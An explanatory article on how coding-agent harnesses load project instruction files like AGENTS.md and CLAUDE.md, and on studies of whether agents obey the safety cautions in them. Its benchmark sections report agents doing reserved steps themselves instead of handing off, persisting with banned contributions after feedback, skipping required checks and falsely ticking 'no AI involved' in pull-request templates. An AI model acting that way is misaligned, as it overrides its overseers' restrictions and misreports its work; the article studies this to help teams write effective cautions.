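# Safety notes in project instruction files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md

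## What project instruction files are and how they reach the agent

Project instruction files are plain-text files that developers put in a code repository to tell an AI coding agent how to work there. The best known are AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. When the agent starts, the program that runs it loads the file and gives the text to the language model before the developer's first request. Much of the text covers routine matters such as build commands and naming conventions. Teams also include cautions, which warn of a danger, forbid an action or require a person's approval for it.

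A company might run a web shop that keeps its customer records in a database. Its developers occasionally change the database's structure, for example by adding a column or dropping a table, using small scripts called migrations. A migration that ran without trouble on a test copy can still destroy records in the production database, which holds the live data. So the team's instruction file contains this caution: "Do not run migrations against the production database. Ask a maintainer first." The caution can only help if it reaches the model, and a text file can fail to reach the model in many ways.

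### The agent, the harness and the context

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as "a model plus a harness." The model only produces text. The harness is the program around it, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, which builds the model's input, runs the commands the model requests and determines which of them need permission. The smallest harness in the study, Mini-SWE-Agent, is about 100 lines of code and has a single tool, the command line.

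*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness and the model work together in Codex. Suppose a developer at the web shop types a request to fix a crash on the orders page. The harness assembles a text and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the developer or a request to run a tool, for instance to list a folder or run the tests. For a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the text and sends the whole text back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool request. One request from a developer can lead to hundreds of tool calls. During those calls, the agent may find that a column is missing, write a migration to add it, and need only one more command to apply it to the live database.

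A session is one continuous run of the agent, from its start to the end of its task or conversation. *Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) defines context as the complete input to a single model call. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call. Codex sends the full conversation with every request, so any effect the safety note has comes from a few words that the model receives again at each step, along with everything added since. When the conversation nears the limit, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary, which is called compaction.

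Instruction files exist because a new session starts with no record of earlier ones. If a developer typed the database caution into yesterday's conversation, today's agent does not have it. Claude Code does save some notes from a developer's corrections, but according to Anthropic's documentation, those notes stay on that developer's machine, so a colleague's agent never receives them. An instruction file in the repository reaches colleagues along with the code.

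### How the files spread

At first, each tool had its own format. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI released in March 2023, used a file named .cursorrules and later a folder of rules. GitHub Copilot used an instructions file in the repository's .github folder. Claude Code, released in February 2025, used CLAUDE.md, and Google's Gemini CLI used GEMINI.md. A team that used several tools had to maintain several copies of the same advice, and a safety note added to one copy protected only the people who used that tool.

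AGENTS.md was an attempt to give instruction files a shared name. OpenAI's Codex adopted it in May 2025, and a public specification followed in August. The format is ordinary Markdown, with no required sections or fixed schema (Kearns, *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*, 2026). In December 2025 OpenAI handed the format to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation. By May 2026, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Agent Instruction Files* (2026), more than 60,000 repositories and over 20 tools used it, and the Agentic AI Foundation had more than 170 members.

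Sixty thousand is a small number compared with all of GitHub. The best estimate of the share of projects that configure an AI coding tool comes from Galster and colleagues. They selected projects that were created before 2024, were still active and had at least two contributors, then used a language model to discard those whose README showed no serious engineering practice. Early in 2026 they searched the remaining 32,564 repositories by file name for any configuration of an AI coding tool and found it in 2,853, or about 9%. The true share today must be higher, because the sample excludes every project created since coding agents came into use and the search was done most of a year ago.

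Galster and colleagues distinguished eight mechanisms by which a repository can configure an agent. Instruction files, which they call context files, were far ahead: 2,586 of the 2,853 repositories had one, and often nothing else. Hooks, scripts that the harness runs at fixed moments and that can block a command outright, turned up in 42. So about nine in ten of these projects relied on prose, and about one in seventy had committed the kind of mechanism that can stop an agent by force. By tool, 1,297 repositories had files for Claude Code, 957 for Copilot and 327 for Cursor, while 493 had an AGENTS.md and nothing specific to any tool. (The count for Codex was four, which means little, because a Codex user rarely needs more than AGENTS.md.)

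### From disk into the context

Suppose the caution is in the instruction file at the root of the shop's repository, and a developer starts the agent in the subfolder services/orders.

Claude Code loads the broadest files first, starting with an organization-wide CLAUDE.md if the company's administrators have installed one. It then loads the developer's personal file, which applies to every project on the machine. Next come the CLAUDE.md files in the working folder and every folder above it, from the top down, each followed by CLAUDE.local.md, a private file that developers keep out of version control. Claude Code joins all of these end to end, and no file replaces another, so a safety note in any of them reaches the agent.

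Codex follows a similar path, except that an override file replaces the AGENTS.md in the same folder. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that Codex takes one personal file from the developer's home folder, then searches from the root of the repository down to the working folder, accepting at most one file per folder. In each folder, it looks first for AGENTS.override.md and then for AGENTS.md. If someone adds an AGENTS.override.md to the root folder to try out a new test command, Codex no longer loads the AGENTS.md beside it, so the database caution is lost along with the old test command.

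Keeping a caution next to what it concerns, in a subfolder such as db, is risky because the agent may not receive it. At launch, Claude Code skips instruction files in folders below the working folder, and it loads each one only after the agent has read or edited another file there. An agent in the root folder can run a migration without opening any file in db, and so without receiving the caution. Codex stops its search at the working folder, so a session that starts at the root does not pick up db/AGENTS.md. An older Codex prompt, which survives under the title *prompt to read AGENTS.md files*, instructed the model to check for such files itself when it worked in a subfolder, which makes delivery depend on the model doing so.

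Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) recommends a method similar to nested files for the rule "migrations are append-only," meaning that nobody should edit an old migration. Claude Code can attach such a rule to a set of file paths and load it when the agent touches a matching file. This works well for the append-only rule because an agent normally opens an old migration before editing it. The similar-sounding caution about production concerns a command, which an agent may run without first touching a matching file. The caution can easily load too late or never, which is a reason to keep it in the root file whatever the folder layout suggests.

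Claude Code also lets one instruction file import another file's text with an @ sign followed by the file's path, through up to four levels of imports. A company might keep its database cautions in one shared file and import it into all its projects. If the shared file is outside the project, Claude Code shows the developer an approval dialog the first time. If the developer declines, the file is not imported and the dialog does not appear again. A caution can also be lost without warning, because Claude Code ignores imports inside backticks, which Markdown uses to mark code, and removes block-level HTML comments before the text reaches the model.

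Size limits vary by tool. Codex stops adding files when their combined size reaches 32 KiB, roughly 5,000 words of English, unless the developer raises the limit. Because it adds files from the root down, it leaves out the ones closest to the working folder first, and the blog KernelTalks reports that it does so without warning. Claude Code loads the whole of any launch-time file up to 4 MiB, far more than an instruction file needs, and skips larger ones entirely. Files that load later, from subfolders, have a much lower limit of 40,000 characters when the model has a window of 200,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). If a file exceeds that limit, the model gets the beginning and a note that it should open the rest itself.

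Subagents are helper agents that the main agent starts for side tasks, each with a fresh context. According to Anthropic's guide to subagents, two of the built-in ones, Explore and Plan, start without any CLAUDE.md to keep research fast and cheap. The other built-in subagents and those that developers define load the file unless the developer has set the omitClaudeMd option. A missing caution matters far more for a custom deployment subagent that has this option set and can run shell commands than for Explore when it is searching code.

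Both vendors provide a way to check which instruction files reached the agent. In Claude Code, `/context all` lists the files loaded at launch, and OpenAI suggests asking Codex to list its instruction sources.

### Which tools load AGENTS.md by default

Until recently, Claude Code was the main exception because it did not load AGENTS.md. Simon Willison's Weblog (2025) quoted Anthropic's official advice at the time, which was to create a CLAUDE.md that imports AGENTS.md. According to Anthropic's changelog, Claude Code began to load AGENTS.md in projects that have no CLAUDE.md on 18 September 2026. Five days later, Anthropic extended this to sessions that run through Amazon, Google or Microsoft clouds. Guides from earlier in the year are unreliable on this point. Daniel Vaughan described the fallback in May, four months before the changelog entry. *AGENTS.md vs CLAUDE.md* (Galstian, 2026) stated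 on 8 September that Claude Code did not load the file, which was correct for another ten days.

By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the working folder or any folder above it. (The developer's personal file in the home folder's .claude directory does not count.) If the shop keeps its caution in AGENTS.md and one developer adds a CLAUDE.local.md with a note about preferred commit messages, that developer's agent will work without the caution, while everyone else's still has it. Code review won't catch this because nothing in the shared repository has changed. Claude Code can be set to load both files, or a CLAUDE.md can include a line that imports AGENTS.md.

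For the other tools, the table below draws on Galster and colleagues (Cursor and Copilot), Galstian (Cascade and Zed) and KernelTalks (Gemini CLI and Aider). Galstian is a vendor's guide and KernelTalks is a personal blog, so a team that depends on Cascade, Zed, Gemini CLI or Aider should check the table's entry for that tool itself.

| Tool | Instruction files of its own | Loads AGENTS.md without extra set-up? |
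|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | CLAUDE.md, CLAUDE.local.md | Yes, if no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md is in the working folder or above it |
| Codex CLI | AGENTS.md, AGENTS.override.md | Yes |
| Cursor | .cursor/rules folder; formerly .cursorrules | Yes, and Cursor now suggests it in place of .cursorrules |
| GitHub Copilot | copilot-instructions.md and an instructions folder, both in .github | Yes; it also supports CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md |
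| Cascade | Its own rules | Yes; nested files become rules for their folder |
| Zed | First match on an ordered list of file names | Only if no earlier name on the list matches; ignores nested files |
| Gemini CLI | GEMINI.md | No; needs a file-name setting |
| Aider | None by default | No; needs a line in its configuration |

Agents that read the same instruction file can handle it differently. Kearns, writing for the foundation that looks after the format, advises projects with nested files to test each agent they rely on.

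### A user message with a wrapper around it

Once the harness finds the file, it adds the text to the agent's context. The context begins with the system prompt, which contains the vendor's standing instructions on how the agent should behave. Messages follow, each labeled with its source. Both Claude Code and Codex add the file's text as a user message rather than as part of the system prompt, which puts it in the same category as the text a developer types.

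The order in which Codex's prompt is assembled is public. Bolin lists a system message, the tool definitions and the model's base instructions, followed by a message that describes the sandbox (the restricted area in which shell commands run) and states when the agent must request permission. The text of the instruction files comes next, then a short note with the working folder and the type of shell, and finally the developer's request. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* shows how the instruction text is formatted, with a heading that names AGENTS.md and the folder the file came from, followed by the contents between a pair of tags labelled INSTRUCTIONS. OpenAI's pages differ on whether several files share one message or get one each, but they all give the role as "user." OpenAI says it trained the model to adhere closely to these instructions but gives no figure for how closely it does.

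Claude Code's wrapper is odder because it seems to contradict itself. In a copy of the program's source code that circulated in 2026, the text before the file's contents describes them as instructions that override default behaviour and that the model must follow exactly. But Dex (2026), in *Getting Claude to Actually Read Your CLAUDE.md*, found that the same wrapper, a block labelled as a system reminder, also includes a statement that the contents "may or may not be relevant." That statement is sensible for most of an instruction file, since commit conventions, for example, have no bearing on a question about a bug. It is awkward for a caution, because the model has to judge relevance for itself, and a database caution looks irrelevant until the step where it matters. Dex suspects that Claude more readily treats sections as optional when the file is longer, but this is an impression from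 daily use, and Dex reports no measurements.

### Rank among other instructions

The choice of a user message matters because vendors train their models to give some sources more weight than others, an ordering called the instruction hierarchy. Bolin gives OpenAI's version, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user, assistant. "Developer" here means whoever built the application around the model (in this case the harness), not the programmer using it. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave, builds on the same idea and by default gives no authority to instructions in tool output.

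The database caution therefore ranks in the middle. If the agent opens an old README with the line "after pulling, run the migrations on production," that text arrives as tool output, and the caution should take precedence. Unfortunately, the same reasoning weakens cautions in nested files. If the harness did not load db/AGENTS.md and the agent opens it on its own initiative, the caution inside also arrives as tool output and carries less authority than the same words would in the root file.

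A direct request from the user takes precedence over the project instruction file. The older Codex prompt explicitly ranked such requests above AGENTS.md, and Kearns describes the same rule for the format in general. If the file requires a maintainer's approval for production migrations and a developer types "apply the migration to production," the agent should follow the request under this rule. That is often right, since the developer may well be a maintainer who has checked everything, but the agent usually can't tell. A new hire and the head of the database team both reach the model as "user," and the hierarchy doesn't distinguish maintainers from other users.

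The harness's own instructions rank above the caution and can conflict with it without mentioning databases. The starting prompt that OpenAI recommends for GPT-5.3-Codex describes the agent as an autonomous senior engineer. It sets a "bias to action" and discourages ending a turn with questions unless the agent is "truly blocked." An agent with the production password in its environment is not blocked in any technical sense, so following "Ask a maintainer first" would mean stopping in the way the prompt discourages. The prompt also prohibits some actions, including destructive Git commands without the user's approval, but none of its prohibitions covers migrations.

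Two instruction files can also contradict each other. A developer's personal file might include "run pending migrations without asking," which was harmless on the hobby project it came from. OpenAI says files closer to the working folder override earlier ones "because they appear later in the combined prompt." No program removes the overridden instruction, so the model receives both and is only expected to give the later one more weight. Anthropic, by contrast, warns that Claude may pick arbitrarily between conflicting instructions, including when a personal rule conflicts with a project rule.

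Anthropic describes these files as "context, not enforced configuration." It says that text in the system prompt carries the most weight with the model. A developer can put the caution there by adding it on the command line when starting Claude Code, but this covers only that session. A colleague who starts the program as usual still gets the caution as a user message, or does not get it at all if the project uses AGENTS.md and contains a stray CLAUDE.local.md.

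## Where to put a caution: instruction file or ordinary documentation

Software projects warned contributors of dangers long before coding agents existed. They put the warnings where people would see them, such as the README, a contributing guide (usually CONTRIBUTING.md), the template that GitHub copies into each new pull request (a proposed change awaiting review), comments beside risky code, or the messages a script prints when run. The web shop may already have a line about production migrations in one of these places. Copying that line into AGENTS.md helps only if the agent has it in context before running the dangerous command and then acts on it.

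If an agent ran a migration because it never opened the contributing guide that contained the caution, moving the caution into a file that the harness loads should help. Moving it is unlikely to change much if the agent already had the caution in context and ran the migration anyway.

### What agents open unprompted

Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, examined logs of 557 real sessions with command-line coding agents. Of the 94,813 actions they extracted, 3,033 touched a documentation file. Agent instruction files accounted for 1,074 of these, READMEs for 197 and contributing guides for one.

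Many of these actions were edits. Excluding those, the agents read or searched instruction files 545 times and READMEs 89 times. The gap in exposure is wider than these counts show, because the logs omit any file that the harness loads at launch unless the agent opens it again. The single visit to a contributing guide is harder to interpret, since some of the projects may not have had such a guide.

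Agents seldom turn to documentation when they run into trouble, so even then they will probably miss a warning in the README. Their next move was to read documentation after only 109 of 2,034 failures (failing tests, failed builds or tool errors), about one in twenty. They were far more likely to read code or try again. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of agents that overstep the limits of their task, also reports, from manual inspection of runs, that agents tend to act before they have read what they need in the repository. An agent whose migration has just failed on the shop's test database will probably not look up the team's migration procedure before its next attempt.

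An agent has little reason to open a pull-request template until it writes up finished work. A line such as "Have you run the tests?" can still help then, because the agent can go back and run them, but a warning about production migrations comes too late if the agent has already run one.

### The same words in two places

The most direct comparison between ordinary documentation and an instruction file comes from *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026). The paper collected 455 rules on AI-generated contributions from 102 open-source communities and focused on four kinds. Refuse rules ban AI-generated contributions. Disclose rules require contributors to declare AI use. Verify rules require certain checks, such as a test run, before submission. Handoff rules reserve a step for a person, such as opening the pull request.

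They built RepoComplianceBench from these rules. It pairs each of 106 real issues from 49 repositories with a rule that was already in force when the issue was open. The agent received the issue and a copy of the repository without the later fix, and had to produce commits and a pull-request description. The researchers tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 in Codex. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

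In the Native condition, the agent worked in the unchanged repository. For Reminder, the researchers added one sentence to AGENTS.md saying that AI-assisted contributions must comply with the repository's AI policy, without giving the policy's content. For Quote, they copied the relevant rule word for word into AGENTS.md. A one-line CLAUDE.md imported AGENTS.md so that Claude Code received it too. Feedback continued from the end of a Native run. If the agent had broken the rule, it received one message in the same session that named the clause and asked for a correction.

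The Quote condition tests placement directly. It keeps the issue and the wording of the rule the same, but moves the rule from a contributing guide or template, which the agent would have to open, into a file that the harness loads. In 19 of the 106 issues, the rule was already in such a file, so the researchers ran those in the Native condition only. The other 87 issues yielded 347 valid Native runs, and the agent opened the file containing the rule in 12 of them (3.5%). Of 248 violations in Native runs, 242 happened without the agent opening that file.

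The table shows compliant runs out of valid runs. The Feedback rows show corrected runs out of runs where the agent received a message.

| Rule | Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Native | 0/29 | 0/29 | 0/30 | 0/30 |
| | Reminder | 0/28 | 0/29 | 1/30 | 0/30 |
| | Quote | 0/27 | 0/29 | 3/30 | 0/30 |
| | Feedback | 4/27 | 2/30 | 0/30 | 7/30 |
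| Disclose | Native | 7/30 | 5/30 | 12/30 | 11/30 |
| | Reminder | 4/29 | 9/29 | 18/30 | 11/30 |
| | Quote | 6/30 | 18/30 | 23/30 | 23/30 |
| | Feedback | 17/23 | 11/25 | 18/19 | 18/19 |
| Verify | Native | 14/26 | 1/25 | 23/25 | 11/26 |
| | Reminder | 12/25 | 2/25 | 21/25 | 12/26 |
| | Quote | 12/26 | 2/26 | 23/25 | 11/26 |
| | Feedback | 13/14 | 27/27 | 2/2 | 16/19 |
| Handoff | Native | 0/9 | 0/9 | 0/9 | 0/10 |
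| | Reminder, Quote | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate |
| | Feedback | 3/9 | 0/9 | 0/9 | 0/10 |

Yang and colleagues report each agent separately, so the totals here are rough sums across agents. Moving the caution into AGENTS.md doubled disclosure, from 35 of 120 runs to 70 of 120, although DeepSeek did not improve. Verification barely changed, from 49 of 102 runs to 48 of 103. The paper's abstract says reminders and quotes improved verification as well as disclosure, but the counts don't support that. Refusals rose from none in 118 runs to 3 in 116, all by GPT-5.5.

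These samples are too small to establish that a behavior never happens. Zero refusals in 30 runs is consistent with a true rate as high as 11.6%, and GPT-5.5's 3 refusals in 30 runs are consistent with a rate from about 2% to 27%. Zero handoffs in 9 runs is consistent with a true rate as high as 33.6%. The web shop's "Ask a maintainer first" is a handoff rule, and the benchmark has no handoff estimate under Quote, so it doesn't show whether moving that sentence into AGENTS.md makes an agent more likely to ask.

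Adding the verification rule to AGENTS.md made almost no difference for either agent, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 nearly always ran the checks with or without the rule, so there was little to improve. GPT-5.3-Codex was able to run the checks but rarely did, even with the rule loaded. It ran them in 1 of 25 runs without the rule and 2 of 26 with it, but in all 27 runs where a message pointed out the omission.

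The runs also show that an agent can read a pull-request template and not follow it. The researchers began each pull-request description with the repository's own template, and some agents ticked a box declaring that no AI had been involved. Others disclosed AI use but named the wrong vendor, with GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek signing their work as Claude. If the shop added a checkbox reading "I have not run migrations against production," an agent's tick would be poor evidence that it hadn't run them.

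### Restraint rules and added-step rules

Disclose and Verify are added-step rules, which require the agent to do something extra, such as writing a sentence or running a test. Refuse and Handoff are restraint rules, which require it to stop, decline or leave a step to a person. After one feedback message, agents corrected 58 of 62 verification failures and 64 of 86 disclosure failures, but only 13 of 117 banned contributions and 3 of 37 missed handoffs. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow instructions that extend their work but resist those that undo it.

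Both sentences of the database caution are restraint rules, so these figures are a bad sign for it. But refusing banned work may be harder for an agent than leaving a database alone, for two reasons. First, the agent had been asked directly to fix the issue, and that request outranks a ban in the repository's files, so an agent that carried on may have been following its training. By contrast, a developer at the shop who asks for a fix to the orders page has not asked for a production migration. Second, the ban required the agent to give up its whole task, while the database caution rules out one command.

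The handoff results, which are closer to the shop's situation, are no better. Agents carried out the reserved step themselves instead of pausing to ask. But that step was often the work they had been assigned, such as implementing the fix, and the results come from about ten issues per agent.

*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that prohibitions as such are not especially hard to follow. It tested twelve models on 60 multi-turn coding tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules spread across the system prompt, tool descriptions, project files, user messages and descriptions of skills (reusable sets of instructions for one kind of task). Models broke rules that forbade an action or capped a quantity in 20.8% of cases, and rules that required an action or set a minimum in 23.8%. The prohibitions included rules such as not leaving generated cache files behind, which an agent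 can obey and still finish its task.

Together, the two studies suggest that the shop's caution is safest when the agent can finish its work without the migration, and that the danger is greatest when the code is ready and the tests pass, but the page will keep crashing until someone adds the missing column to the live database. Neither study tested that last situation, so this is an inference from how the failures are distributed.

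Yang and colleagues also argue that stronger models are harder to restrain. Their evidence is that GPT-5.5 withdrew none of 30 banned contributions after feedback, while GPT-5.3-Codex withdrew 2 of 30. That difference could easily be chance, and GPT-5.5 was the only model that refused any banned work when the rule was in AGENTS.md.

A high compliance rate can also mislead, because some rules match what a model does anyway. Huang and colleagues ran tasks with the rule removed to find which rules went against the models' habits. Every model did worse on those rules, by 5.8 percentage points on average. The absolute levels are uncertain, because a language model helped with most of the scoring and a different model agreed with its verdicts only 62% of the time. The shop's caution is similarly hard to judge by results, because months without a production migration may mean that the caution works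 or that no agent had a reason to run one.

### Telling the agent to read the guide

A team that doesn't want to copy all of a long contributing guide into AGENTS.md could instead add an instruction to read the guide. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents respond to such an instruction. Its benchmark, SWE-CC, contains 823 mandatory policies from the contributor documentation of 12 open-source projects, each turned into a small program that checks whether an agent complied. The tasks are 500 bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, extended so that the agent must also make a commit and write a pull-request description. Four models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5) were run 8,000 times in total, using two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands.

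In the Native setting, the researchers gave the agent the web address of the project's guidelines in the task prompt and told it to fetch and read them before starting work. In the Consolidated setting, they put the extracted policies into one local file and told the agent to read that first. RepoComplianceBench uses "Native" differently, for a setting where nobody mentioned the rules to the agent.

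Even with an explicit instruction, agents tried to fetch the guidelines in only 28.9% of Native runs and obtained any policy text in 12.6%. Some attempts failed because the harness cut off long output or the agent mishandled the page's character encoding. Models differed widely. In OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Luna tried to fetch the guidelines in 75.6% of runs and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 2.8%. Agents opened the local file far more often, in 91.6% of runs.

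Supplying the rules this way raised compliance by 8.75 percentage points on average, from 55.7% to 64.4% in mini-SWE-agent and from 58.2% to 67.0% in OpenHands. The share of bugs fixed barely changed. The gain in compliance looks small compared with the increase in the number of runs that had the rules in context. If reading the rules accounts for the whole gain, compliance rose by an average of roughly 11 points in the additional runs that read them. Even with the rules supplied, agents broke about a third of those that applied. The checking programs are also imperfect. Two reviewers examined 150 of them and accepted an estimated 87%.

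The benefit depended on whether the agent could have guessed the rule. Django requires an issue number in commit messages and Flask prohibits one, so an agent has to read the guide to know which applies. In mini-SWE-agent, compliance with commit conventions rose from 59.9% to 87.0%. Compliance with language and framework style, which models mostly follow by habit, rose from 84.0% to 85.1%. Compliance was lowest in both settings for policies on AI-assisted contributions, rising from 15.3% to 26.6%. An agent also can't guess who has to approve a migration at the shop, which is a good reason to write it down. But the AI policies are also project-specific, and agents broke most of them even when given the text.

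SWE-CC is a less direct test of placement than Quote. Its Consolidated setting changed the location of the rules, but also condensed them from pages of prose into a list of short statements. Its file also differs from AGENTS.md because the harness did not load it, so the agent had to open it when told to. A true instruction file would get the rules to the agent more reliably, particularly for Kimi K2.5 in mini-SWE-agent, which opened the local file in only 42.6% of runs and improved by one point.

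The shop could keep a long migration procedure in the repository instead of on a company wiki, and put "Before any database work, read docs/migrations.md" in AGENTS.md. The database caution is hardly longer than that pointer, so putting it directly in AGENTS.md makes more sense.

### Why agents leave the guide unopened

Yang and colleagues attribute the unopened files to how vendors design and train coding agents. An agent starts a session with a repository and an issue, and its objective is to resolve the issue. That objective doesn't reward reading CONTRIBUTING.md or the pull-request template. The researchers inferred this from the agents' behavior, since they studied finished products and not their training.

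The explanation fits much of the data. Agents do read documentation when it helps with their task. Gao and Chen counted 301 actions on task descriptions and requirements, and another 760 on the plans and notes that agents write for themselves. The explanation also explains why GPT-5.5 ran the required checks in 23 of 25 Native runs even though agents almost never opened the policy files, since running tests helps to fix a bug whether or not a policy requires it.

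SWE-CC shows that reward alone cannot explain whether agents read guidelines. Its task prompt made reading them part of the job, but most agents still skipped the web pages. Under a nearly identical instruction, they opened the local file nine times out of ten. The effort of fetching a web page, or a tendency to stay within the repository, also seems to matter.

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, report a result that is even harder to reconcile with it. They planted complete solutions in three benchmarks, so agents could succeed just by using them. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks carried out through app commands, agents saw on a help page that one command "returns the complete solution to this task" in over 90% of attempts, but used the command in fewer than 7%. The models were older, and an agent trained not to cheat might ignore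 a leaked answer on purpose. Even so, the result suggests that an agent won't necessarily act on a plain, relevant sentence just because it is in its context.

Agents also break rules that the harness has already loaded. *ContextCov* (2026), a study that turns instruction files into automatic checks, separates two causes. The model may not attend to the rule as it writes (omission), or it may put common code patterns or quick completion of the task ahead of the rule (override). The distinction comes from exploratory conversations about the instruction file of Microsoft's VS Code editor, which includes the line "NEVER use `npm run compile` to compile TypeScript files." GPT-5.3-Codex's skipped checks look like omission, because one message corrected them. The banned contributions look more like override. Yang and colleagues suspect that training has never rewarded an agent for stopping, and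 they propose to test this by training one with that reward.

### Tool text and code comments

Some harnesses let a team define its own tools, so the shop could give the agent a dedicated migration tool and put the caution in the tool's description. The model would receive the caution before its first action, along with the tool it applies to. In Huang and colleagues' main tasks, models followed 83.1% of rules in tool descriptions, 79.1% in project files, 73.6% in system prompts and 54.5% in user messages. These figures don't show which place works best, because each place held different rules, and every rule in the user messages went against what the models usually do.

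A separate pilot with nine older models is more informative. The researchers put two contradictory style rules in different places, then swapped them in fresh runs so that neither rule had an advantage. The models gave joint first priority to system prompts, project files and user messages, then to tool descriptions and last to skill descriptions. Only six of the nine models showed this exact order, and four pairs of style rules are weak evidence about a database caution. Still, the order is a reason to keep the caution in AGENTS.md even if the migration tool's description repeats it. The pilot cannot show whether a caution works better in AGENTS.md or in a contributing guide, because "project files" covered both.

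The migration script could also print the caution when someone runs it. The agent would then see it when it is relevant, although tool output carries little authority. The success of Feedback with added-step rules suggests that a well-timed message can work where a standing rule does not. But those messages arrived as part of the conversation and after the violation, when the agent could still run a test it had skipped. An agent cannot restore a column it has dropped, so the script would have to print the caution and exit before touching the database.

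There appears to be no published test of whether agents obey README warnings or "do not edit" comments in code. Dhuri's *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) came closest, using a service whose documentation marked an old route "do not use," but 15 runs per condition were too few to settle the question. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) treats comments as able to steer how an agent explores a repository, but does not test comments that forbid an action. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) found that when AGENTS.md conflicts with the existing code, agents usually follow the file even if it is out of date, but it did not test conflicts between the file and a warning in a comment.

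Without such tests, the best guide is whether the agent has to open the file before it can do the damage, as with nested instruction files. "Do not edit: generated file" at the top of a file has a fair chance of being in context. The agent is unlikely to see a comment reading "production, ask a maintainer first" in the shop's database settings, because the migration command reads those settings itself.

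## Which cautions to write and how to word them

A team that keeps its cautions in the root instruction file has to decide which dangers to include and what to say about each. Researchers have tested some of these choices, but mostly by measuring whether agents solved their tasks, which is a poor proxy for whether they heeded a warning. Teams therefore still have to use their judgment for several choices of wording.

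### What projects write

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) reports a 16 October 2026 census of all 22,854 public GitHub repositories in thirteen languages that had at least 1,000 stars and a recent update. Of these, 6,006 (26.3%) had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the root folder, compared with 9% of the older projects that Galster and colleagues studied.

Zarzycki used language models to split the files into 341,852 statements, each with one claim or instruction, and to classify them. The main percentages come from 992 repositories that Claude Sonnet 5.5 classified in full. Of these projects, 98.2% had at least one rule, 80.9% marked a rule as mandatory and 77.8% prohibited something. But prohibitions averaged only 15.8% of a project's directives (statements that instruct the agent rather than describe the project). Plain imperatives without a "must" or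 "never" were the most common form.

Instruction files cover security less often than testing. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories that used Claude Code, Codex or Copilot. Its content analysis found security instructions in 14.8% of files and test procedures in 75.9%. Zarzycki applied the same categories in 2026 and estimated that 28% of files covered security, against 17% of the AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files in the earlier study. Teams may have become more careful, but the increase could come entirely from the two studies sampling different kinds of projects. The topic labels are also rough. The models' subject labels matched Zarzycki's hand coding of 60 statements barely half the time or less, depending on the model.

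The census does not give the share of projects that require a person's approval for some step. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) comes closer. Yan searched 481 public CLAUDE.md files for words such as "never," "only" and "ask before," and a language model identified 870 of the resulting lines as security rules. The model put 290 under authorization and approval, 248 under destructive commands, 140 under secrets, 54 under personal data and 34 under network access. The other 104 fell outside these categories. Approval may not really be the largest category, because a human annotator put 37 rules under authorization and the model classed 10 of those as destructive commands. The two categories are hard to separate in rules like the web shop's caution, which forbids running a destructive command without approval.

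Most projects write few such rules. The 870 rules came from 201 of the 481 repositories, and half of those 201 had two or fewer. The true numbers are higher, because the word search missed about a third of the security rules in 50 files that an annotator read in full.

### Five kinds of caution

The examples below, reported by Yan and Kearns, come from real projects. The last column matters for wording because it shows what the agent must recognize before it can follow each caution.

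| Kind | Example | What the agent must recognize |
|---|---|---|
| Protected files or data | "the backend reads but never writes portfolio.locked_amount" | A named file, folder or field |
| Forbidden command | "do not run rails credentials" | A named command |
| Approval step | "commit and push only when asked" | Whether someone has given permission |
| Secrets and personal data | "never log passwords, tokens, IBAN, or customer location" | What counts as sensitive, wherever it appears |
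| Secure coding | "do not use eval() or assign directly to document.cookie" | A pattern in the code it is writing |

A caution about a path or command can name exactly what it covers. An approval rule also has to make clear who can approve and what counts as approval. The instructions for Microsoft's Azure SDK for Go reduce the ambiguity by listing the actions that need a person, including releases and license changes. Rules about secrets leave more to the model's judgment, because no list of file names covers every place where a password might appear.

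Kearns suggests testing each candidate line by asking whether knowing it would change what the agent does. For example, the AGENTS.md for Kubo, a Go implementation of the IPFS file-sharing protocol, contains an instruction to run `make build` rather than `go build`, because the project's Makefile supplies settings that the standard command lacks. An experienced Go developer could easily get this wrong. Whether to credit an AI tool in commit messages is also worth a line, because projects disagree about it. Among files with rules on commit messages, Zarzycki found that 7.4% prohibited such credit and 3.5% required it.

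By the same test, a general reminder such as "never commit secrets" is less worth including, since a current model probably avoids committing them anyway. The reminder becomes more useful if it names an unusual file where the project keeps its keys. Kearns points out that the instruction file itself should never contain credentials. The shop can name the variable that holds the production database's address, but should leave out the address and password.

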